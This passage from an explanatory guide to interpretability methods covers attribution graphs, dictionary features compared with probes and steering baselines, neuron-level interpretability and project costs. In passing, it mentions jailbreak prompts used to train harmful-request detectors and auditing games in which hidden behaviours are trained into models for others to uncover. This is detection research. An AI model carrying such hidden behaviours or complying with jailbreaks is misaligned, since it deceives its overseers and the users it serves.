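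Hanna and colleagues went further and replaced Texas with California. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, so their features differ from those in the table. They took the California features from a graph for a prompt about Oakland. On the Dallas question, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the model's top answer at 0.303.

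These interventions are very strong, and values that far from normal can break a model. But a broken model would be unlikely to name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had added. The result is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, though it does not show how much the normal answer depends on that representation rather than on the shortcuts.

### Comparison with a circuit found by hand

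| | Wang and colleagues' circuit | The Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A task, matching prompts, and hypotheses about heads | One prompt and a set of transcoders |
| What it covers | One task, over many prompts | One prompt |
| Left unexplained | The MLPs, and some of the backup heads | Error nodes, inactive features, and why heads attend where they do |
| How researchers test it | Replace or disable heads and measure the whole task | Change groups of features and watch the output |

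Most of the guessing with a graph comes after it is built, when a person has to name and group the features. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate that this takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used language models to do this work on 15 existing graphs and got useful annotations, even though the grouping method ignored which layer and token each feature came from.

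Because a graph covers one prompt, Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace" of a program. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The features can also hide the general rule. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the sum. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" such shapes into separate entries, like those of a lookup table.

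A task with a known circuit allows a more direct comparison. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out by hand how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders on the same model and graphed the same task. It quickly found relevant features, but the circuit looked different from the one found by hand. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Another group promoted large numbers whatever the year was. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the narrow features are probably a result of training for sparsity, and graphs for many different years might reveal a more general circuit.

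Error nodes limit graphs in another way, because they have no inputs and any path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they could not trace why the model refused. Ordinary graphs also leave out inactive features, even though these sometimes matter. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names switch off. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

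Fixed attention is a bigger problem for the task Wang and colleagues studied, where the interesting part is how earlier heads steer the Name Movers. A graph would show that John's name reached the output, but not why the model attended to John instead of Mary. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts like this.

The tests of a graph are also less complete than those of Wang and colleagues, who measured how much of the task their whole circuit could do. Ameisen and colleagues do not score their simplified diagrams of named groups of features, because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". Instead, they test particular claims. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for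 a final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

Across many pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the later feature actually changed when the earlier one was removed. One layer after a change, the effects in the transcoder version and the real model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A beginner should therefore trust a short link in a graph more than a long chain, and test the chain's middle steps as well as its final output.

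### More models, and graphs that include attention

The first version of the library worked only with models in TransformerLens. Since January 2026, it has also supported nnsight, so it can work with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Chanin and colleagues say that adding a new model takes only a simple mapping of where its parts are, though the model also needs transcoders for its MLPs. The nnsight version is slower, and the README of *circuit-tracer* describes it as experimental. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that tracing took seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and only a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

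The same update added Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The transcoders that McDougall and colleagues trained for these models have a skip connection, an extra linear path from input to output. The library at first left this path out when computing errors, which made the error nodes look too large. Decode Research fixed the bug on 14 January 2026, so Gemma 3 graphs generated before then are worth regenerating. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since extended the method to prompts with images on Gemma 3 4B.

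Work on attention started with the large gap that fixed patterns had left. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, asked why the model looked there. A head's attention score, before the scores for different tokens compete, is a product of two residual streams, one at the token that is looking and one at the token it looks at. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

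score = Σ (feature i where the head looks from) × (feature j where it looks) × (a weight for the pair)

Some of the largest pairs involved a feature for names of aunts and uncles, active on "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature only in the attention scores of the heads that mattered, the model began to predict common names for aunts instead. They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, probably because later heads took over when earlier ones stopped attending to "Sally". Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they disabled the Name Movers. When Kamath and colleagues held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

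Transcoders were used to keep effects through the MLPs linear, but the number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore went back to sparse autoencoders on every layer's residual stream. Each edge then crosses only one layer, but effects through the MLPs are no longer linear.

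The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University keeps the transcoders and adds Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that the combination recovered the circuit for repeating an earlier pattern in a two-layer model, which was too simple to show much else. Neuronpedia has offered graphs that combine both kinds of feature for Qwen3-1.7B since April 2026, and Lin and colleagues used one to redraw the Dallas example. Attention features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that clicking on an attention feature lists the features, singly and in pairs, that made it attend from one token to another.

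Another approach changes the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that each head attends to few tokens. In ten graphs, including some for Wang and colleagues' task, explaining 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in the original. But these graphs describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may work differently.

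## Testing whether the dictionary beats simpler methods

Labelling features, steering with them and tracing circuits all take work that a simpler method might make unnecessary. In 2025 and 2026, several teams compared dictionaries with simpler methods, which usually did better when researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. It is less clear whether dictionaries are better at finding things nobody expected, partly because that is harder to test.

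### Setting up a fair comparison

Most uses of a dictionary have an obvious simpler rival:

| Use | Simplest rival | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept | Linear probe | Learns from labelled examples how to weight each number in the activation |
| Detecting or steering | Difference of means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and uses the result as a direction |
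| Steering | Prompting | Asks the model in words |
| Finding patterns in a dataset | Text search | Looks for passages by keyword or by meaning |
| Explaining a computation | Raw neurons | Uses the units the model already has |
| Showing that a feature means something | Random dictionary | Repeats the analysis with random directions |

A fair comparison gives every method the same examples and the same amount of tuning, then scores them on examples that weren't used to train, tune or select any of them. Researchers can easily break the last condition with dictionaries because they have so many layers, widths and L0s to try. Suppose a researcher tests 20 dictionary probes on 100 examples, and each probe is right 80% of the time in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by about 4 percentage points, so if the probes make independent mistakes, the best one will score about 87%. It would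 then seem to beat a single probe on the raw activations that is also right 80% of the time in the long run.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagined a researcher who uses a validation set to choose among five ordinary kinds of classifier, with ten settings for each, for a given task. Then they added classifiers built on dictionary features to the options. If the features offer something the other methods lack, the score on a separate test set should rise.

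Beginners can compare three methods for detecting a concept in a few lines. Here `x` holds one activation per text, `f` holds the feature activations for the same texts, and `y` is 1 for texts that contain the concept and 0 for the rest:

```python
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.metrics import roc_auc_score

pos, neg = y_train == 1, y_train == 0
probe = LogisticRegression(C=0.01, max_iter=1000).fit(x_train, y_train)
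diff = x_train[pos].mean(0) - x_train[neg].mean(0)
best = (f_train[pos].mean(0) - f_train[neg].mean(0)).argmax()

print("probe", roc_auc_score(y_test, probe.decision_function(x_test)))
print("difference of means", roc_auc_score(y_test, x_test @ diff))
print("best feature", roc_auc_score(y_test, f_test[:, best]))
```

The score, called the AUC, is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The setting `C` controls how closely the probe fits the training examples. Researchers should use a validation set to choose `C`, the layer and the dictionary.

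### Detecting a known concept

The DeepMind experiment on harmful requests was meant to test dictionaries on a task where they seemed likely to do well. Smith and colleagues reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts. The harmful requests came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying, such as an instruction to play a role. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

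A linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single dictionary feature could fit even the training prompts. Probes using about 20 features fitted the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

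Reconstruction error was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the information the dictionary lost mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers could not tell how much of the remaining gap arose because the dictionary had learned the concept of harmful intent badly, and how much because the model has no simple concept of it.

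The linear probe was nearly perfect, so no dictionary could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. To find tasks that are harder for probes, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them mainly on Gemma 2 9B. With plenty of training examples, a dictionary probe scored best on the validation set for 14 tasks, but including dictionary probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score.

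They then cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one of the two answers rare, or mislabeled up to half the examples. On average, the features did not improve results in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, a dictionary probe often did worse than an ordinary one.

For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase at all, and a reader can't tell this from its label, "mentions of living rooms".

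Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak baseline can make features look good. Anthropic researchers had reported that features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with probes that read only the last token, features won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% when both read only the last token. Much of this gain came from reading the whole prompt, since the features' share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that also did so.

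### Steering towards a known concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, at two layers of each model. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the dictionary's labels on Neuronpedia. The methods that needed training had 144 examples per concept, and GPT-4o-mini had included the concept in half of them. The detection test also had difficult cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

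To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. They combined the scores like this:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent answer that is full of the concept but only partly follows the instruction gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If it ignores the instruction, it gets 0. The averages over the four layers were:

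| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

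Bad labels explain most of the features' poor detection score. Feature 6510, for example, would do badly at detecting scientific theories because it really responds to words that begin with S. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words, without looking inside the model, did almost as well.

Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so using it as the only steering baseline would make a dictionary look better than it is.

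Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that these results understate how well dictionaries work. They used tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of automatic labels. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest, and kept up to 50 of the best matches. They also favoured features with a clear effect on the model's output, though this filter made only a modest difference.

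With these features and tags, steering scores for several forums were about level with AxBench's LoRA scores and far above its difference-of-means scores, though prompting still did best. When Jørgensen and Hansen picked features at random and used the Neuronpedia labels, steering did about as badly as in AxBench. The improvement therefore came largely from choosing and labelling the features better.

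The comparison with LoRA is not entirely even, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved with the simpler tags, so LoRA might have too. They kept only tags that matched a feature well, so their result shows that some features steer well, but the dictionary may have no good feature for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

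Label scores also predict steering poorly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries on three models, using five architectures and six values of L0. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a dictionary's average label score and its average steering score was 0.298. In about 65% of pairs, then, the dictionary with better labels also steered better, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

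The link was strongest at an L0 of about 50, where τ was 0.54, and disappeared at high L0. But each L0 had only 15 dictionaries, and Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference to steering.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 53% on average compared with the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, label scores no longer predicted at all how well a feature steered the model. Trying features out is therefore a better way for a beginner to choose them for steering than looking for the clearest label.

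### Comparing with a random dictionary

A researcher can also check whether training the dictionary made any difference, without comparing it to another method. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this by testing partly random dictionaries on trained models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. Earlier, Heap and colleagues had tested ordinary dictionaries on models with random weights.

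One version fixed every feature's direction at random and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's weights and trained the directions. A third let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with the random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

The third version came close to fully trained dictionaries on all the usual tests. It scored 0.87 against their 0.90 on automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact without disturbing others. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with their 85%.

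However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 still lets a feature's direction change a lot during training. In the earlier example with two-number activations, a feature that starts at Q = (0, 1) could move to R = (0.6, 0.8). The dictionaries with completely fixed directions are a stricter test. They did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on changing facts. But they matched fully trained dictionaries at detecting a concept with one feature, where both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225. A dictionary has so many features that some will track almost any concept by chance.

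Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts. When some concepts were common and others rare, four architectures each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. As on SynthSAEBench, good reconstruction did not guarantee that a dictionary had found the right concepts.

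They describe their findings as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Beginners can apply the same check to a single finding. Anyone who searched 16,384 features for the best detector of a concept should also search 16,384 random directions, using the same examples. The dictionary's feature is interesting only if it clearly beats the best random direction.

### What the losses count against

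Sam Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, thinks the probing experiments reveal little about dictionaries in particular, because they test whether a classifier performs better on unfamiliar data when it relies on a few concepts that people can understand. It may not, even with a perfect dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their study.

Marks thinks that when a dictionary performs worse than a method that requires no understanding of the model, this is mainly evidence that interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that task. Marks counts linear probes as such a method when researchers use only the probes' outputs and never examine the directions the probes learned. Faults such as poor reconstruction or muddled features do count against dictionaries specifically.

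Nanda replied that dictionaries should help with tasks people care about, and detecting harmful intent is one of them. He would have been satisfied with a close second place, but the size of the gap suggested that the dictionary had not captured the right concepts.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the dataset's labels for harmful intent may differ slightly from how the model represents it. A linear probe learns to match the labels because it trains on them. A dictionary might learn the model's representation instead, which would make it worse at matching the labels but more useful for predicting what the model will do. In that case, predicting whether the model refuses a request would be a better test. The DeepMind experiment cannot settle this because Smith and colleagues labelled prompts by what the user wanted, not by whether the model refused.

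Marks's argument limits what the probing results show about dictionaries, but it gives someone choosing a tool little reason to prefer one. If a linear probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, it is still the better choice, regardless of why it outperforms the dictionary.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Researchers must choose a concept before they can train a linear probe or use the other trained methods in AxBench. A dictionary can reveal concepts they had not thought of, and Nanda considers this its most promising use.

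The dictionary helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of its best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, and when they checked, only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before running the final comparison, in which the linear probe beat the dictionary. They are not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

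Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar problems, one of them in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human ones often ended in a space.

The other dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature for ungrammatical text didn't match many of the labels, and the feature often seemed to be right. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from about 25% of the labels. On these sentences, the feature matched the language models considerably more often than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels did.

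However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find both problems without a dictionary. For example, when they ran an ordinary probe for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of other writing, it responded most strongly to punctuation. In both cases, though, they had looked at the dictionary's features first, so they already knew what to look for. Their comparison shows that an ordinary probe can reveal these problems, but not that a researcher using only a probe would have noticed them.

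Auditing games are a better test of discovery. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and others try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game that Marks worked on, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to the dictionary. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than expected. But this search requires access to the training data, which outsiders often don't have.

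In Marks and colleagues' paper, a person removed gender-related features from a classifier of professions. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on this task. Marks is now less confident that the feature method will succeed on harder problems, but still sees a use for it when researchers know about an unwanted pattern and have no labelled data that separates it from the intended one. Deleting words would not help with a pattern that isn't tied to particular words.

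Another participant suggested treating dictionaries like clustering, which groups similar data and gives people ideas to check. This is a modest but reasonable case for dictionaries, and it holds even if the features are not the model's true concepts. But the features must suggest useful ideas with less effort than reading the data or prompting the model, and they may not if someone has to train the dictionary first.

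### Whether neurons were readable after all

In autumn 2026, researchers returned to an even simpler method, reading the model's own neurons. This challenges the original reason for using sparse autoencoders, which was that neurons mixed too many concepts.

In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image-recognition model that did much to create this belief. One of its neurons was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

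Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer had seemed interpretable, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

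The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis, and not everyone accepts it. Chris Potts, who worked on AxBench, considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Cammarata's colleagues followed with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They tested a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the MLPs used at each layer and set the rest to zero. This raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also grouped the situations in which each neuron matters by context and purpose. Most neurons had only one such group, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,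 2026).

The result for the Qwen model carried over only partly to others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token rose with size, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. A person therefore has more neurons to read in a large model, even if every one is clear. For comparison, the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries aim for 10 to 100 active features at each site, though with some reconstruction error.

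Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks muddled when judged by the texts that activate it, and its automatic label does not mention John, but its output has one simple effect.

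They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

These results are consistent with earlier evidence that neurons respond to a mixture of texts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared how neurons and dictionary features respond to different concepts, and found that features are more specific. That still favours dictionaries for people who want a clear list of the passages that activate each unit, but it matters less to people who want to know how a unit affects the output.

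A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether neurons are useful in practice. It selected neurons using activating passages, automatic descriptions and the tokens each neuron promotes, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

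This weakens the case for training a dictionary on an MLP, as does Arora and colleagues' finding that neurons can describe circuits as sparsely as dictionary features do. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The case for dictionaries is less affected on the residual stream, which has no neurons. A dictionary there can also summarise what many neurons and attention heads have added to the stream.

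Beginners can already run projects with neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes an exploratory project on Gemma 2 2B that used only TransformerLens. It selected neurons with the same kind of slope-based estimate that Marks and colleagues used for features. The estimate was good at picking candidates but overestimated the effects of large changes. The project covered one model and a few kinds of prompt, so it shows only that the approach can work. It did not compare neurons with dictionaries.

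### Choosing a method by question

| Question | Start with | Add a dictionary when |
|---|---|---|
| Does this text contain a known concept? | A linear probe, or difference of means | The probe may have learned an accidental pattern |
| How can the model be made to write about something? | Prompting, then fine-tuning | The aim is to learn what a feature does |
| What separates two sets of texts? | Reading a sample and text search | These give no explanation, or there is too much text to read |
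| What does this MLP contribute? | Its neurons | Too many neurons matter at once to read them all |
| What information does the residual stream hold? | Probes for every concept that seems likely | The important concept may be one that nobody has thought of |

Researchers should always try the simple method before looking at any features, because once they know what the dictionary found, they can't fairly judge whether they would have found it without the dictionary.

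## What became cheaper for newcomers and what became dearer

The total work in a dictionary project includes the hours spent trying the simple method first and the work other people put into the dictionary before the project began. Free tools have almost eliminated some of the work and expense of a first project, but they have increased other parts or moved them to a later stage.

| Cost | What happened to it |
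|---|---|
| Computing | Fell to almost nothing for small models, because a few teams pay it in advance |
| Storage | Fell for the same reason |
| Code | Fell, first with shared libraries and then with coding agents |
| Time to a first result | Fell from about a day to minutes |
| Knowledge | Moved from how attention heads work to how dictionaries go wrong |
| Judgement | Moved from before the first experiment to after it, and rose |
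| Dependence on others | Rose |

### What a suite costs to make

For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3. When they announced the release, Lieberum and colleagues put it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. The two figures agree, since both come to between 6 and 7 × 10²² operations. One A100 running at half its rated speed would need roughly 13 years for that. At a rental price of $1.50 an hour, the bill would be about $170,000. (This is only an estimate, because DeepMind used its own chips.)

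A single wide dictionary is more manageable. Eight of DeepMind's older TPUv3 chips process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of 131,000 features. Training on 8 billion tokens therefore takes about a day:

8 billion / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 88,000 seconds ≈ 24 hours

Storage was the stranger problem. An activation in Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 numbers, and the team stored each number in 4 bytes. For one site in one layer, that makes

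8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

or about 100 tebibytes (TiB), the slightly larger unit that Lieberum and colleagues use. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes, roughly as much as a million copies of English Wikipedia. They kept all this because they wanted to retrain dictionaries with different settings whenever they liked. By their calculations, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. But the disks also had to be fast. Training one dictionary for the 9B model without delays meant reading more than a gibibyte per second, so the team built servers that let several training jobs share the same data.

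For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. The dictionaries that span layers were especially demanding, because the computation in a simple implementation grows with the square of the number of layers. The team made this growth roughly linear with code that skips inactive features. They also saved time by building these dictionaries from finished single-layer ones.

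A newcomer downloads only the trained dictionary. The practice dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B takes up 0.3 GB, while the activations used to train it took up about 37 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Someone who uses Neuronpedia's website doesn't need to download even the dictionary. The site's *Introduction* describes free tools "with no setup and no GPU".

One person saves less than these totals suggest, because nobody was going to train 2,000 dictionaries for a first project. A newcomer who needs one dictionary for a small model could train it in a few hours for a few dollars, so the release saves that person an afternoon and some frustration. The saving is much larger for anyone who wants to follow a computation through every layer, which is the use Lieberum and colleagues had in mind. McDougall and colleagues themselves note that a good suite is still expensive compared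 with linear probes or simple steering directions, which need no dictionary.

The largest open models are still out of most newcomers' reach. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Ten machines with eight GPUs each can collect them in six hours. Renting those 480 GPU-hours might cost $1,500, not including training the dictionary. The engineering is probably the bigger obstacle, since Goodfire had to modify the internals of a fast inference server, and a simpler approach on the same machines would have taken close to a week.

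### Code and the first result

Shared libraries reduced the amount of code that both circuit and dictionary projects had to write, but some awkward work remained. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a trade-off between the two main libraries. TransformerLens gives the parts of every model the same names, but someone has to adapt it by hand to each new architecture, and its numbers can differ slightly from the original model's. NNsight runs the original model exactly but has no standard names, so code for one model may not work on another. Dumas's library adds standard names to NNsight.

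The time to a first result fell the most. A newcomer can type a sentence into Neuronpedia and get a list of labelled features. According to Neuronpedia, a search that nobody has run before takes about ten seconds longer, or much longer when the shared GPUs are busy. With activation patching, a newcomer must pick a behaviour, write matching prompts and choose something to measure before getting a first result.

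Few real newcomers or their mentors have written about what slowed them after that point, so it is hard to say. Lin and colleagues report that they and other people on the site often ask which tools are new, who has extended circuit tracing, and whether anyone has replicated a given paper. Finding earlier work evidently takes time, even when running it is quick. The best-documented delay is still the days experienced people spent finding the fault in Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, even though they had all the code and could talk to the person who wrote it.

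### A budget for two starter projects

A rough budget for two newcomer projects shows where the savings go. In the first, a newcomer uses 100 pairs of prompts to look for the attention heads that make GPT-2 small choose "he" or "she" after a name. In the second, a newcomer tests whether Gemma 2 2B has a feature for apologies, and whether that feature detects them as well as simpler methods do, using a million tokens of text and two released dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 features.

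The memory and computing figures follow from the models' sizes. The hours are estimates for someone who programs in Python but has never done interpretability research.

| | Circuit in GPT-2 small | Feature study on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for models and dictionaries | 0.5 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Computing, in operations | 7 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Learning the method | 20 hours | 15 hours |
| Installing and loading | 1 hour | 3 hours |
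| Writing prompts or collecting texts | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Getting a first result | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Working out what the parts do | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| Checks | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Comparison with simpler methods | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Total | 61 hours | 54 hours |

The circuit project runs on a laptop. The feature study needs about 13 times as much memory and 70 times as much computing, but neither matters much, because a free GPU on Google Colab has enough memory and would process the million tokens in several minutes.

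The feature study takes only about a tenth less time than the circuit, and eight more hours of checking would make it the longer project. Without the last two lines, which cover checks and comparisons, the circuit takes 49 hours and the feature study 32, a saving of about a third. If these guesses are anywhere near right, checking later takes up most of the time that dictionaries seem to save a careful person.

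The feature study needs more checks because a feature could be an accident of the dictionary's width or random seed, whereas an attention head is a part of the model. The newcomer has to check the dictionary, the label and the feature's effect, and look for a match in the second dictionary, before running the simpler methods. For the circuit, the newcomer patches in both directions, tries a wider range of prompts, disables first the circuit and then everything outside it, and compares the circuit with the same number of randomly chosen heads.

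It has become easier to check whether a feature also appears in a dictionary trained from a different random seed. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries trained from different seeds for four layers of each Gemma 3 model, though for only one combination of width and L0. A newcomer studying one of those layers can download a second dictionary and look for the same feature there. For Gemma 2, they would have to train one.

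The circuit project should end with an account of how a small model does one task, while the feature study ends with a claim about one feature in a more capable model. Explaining how Gemma uses that feature would need a circuit graph and more hours of work.

### Less to know at first, more to judge later

Someone who starts with dictionaries can put off learning how attention heads pass information between tokens, but they have to learn about absorption, dead features, reconstruction error and the difference between a base model and a chat model. These are facts about a tool, and some of them will be useless if researchers stop using it, while knowledge of how attention works applies to almost any project on a language model.

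Newcomers have to use their judgement later in a project with a sparse autoencoder than in one with patching, and their mistakes are harder to notice. In patching, a badly chosen pair of prompts often produces a map in which nothing stands out, so the newcomer soon knows that something is wrong. The wrong label on feature 6510 looked sensible, and a project could have relied on it for weeks.

Newcomers also cannot rely on a score to judge a dictionary's quality. Both Gemma Scope papers warn that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure. A mentor who knows the usual faults may therefore be more useful to a dictionary project than to a circuit project, where the standard tests are older and measure the behaviour directly. That would be odd for tools meant to let people start without a laboratory, but there is no record of mentors' hours to check it against.

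### Depending on other people's dictionaries

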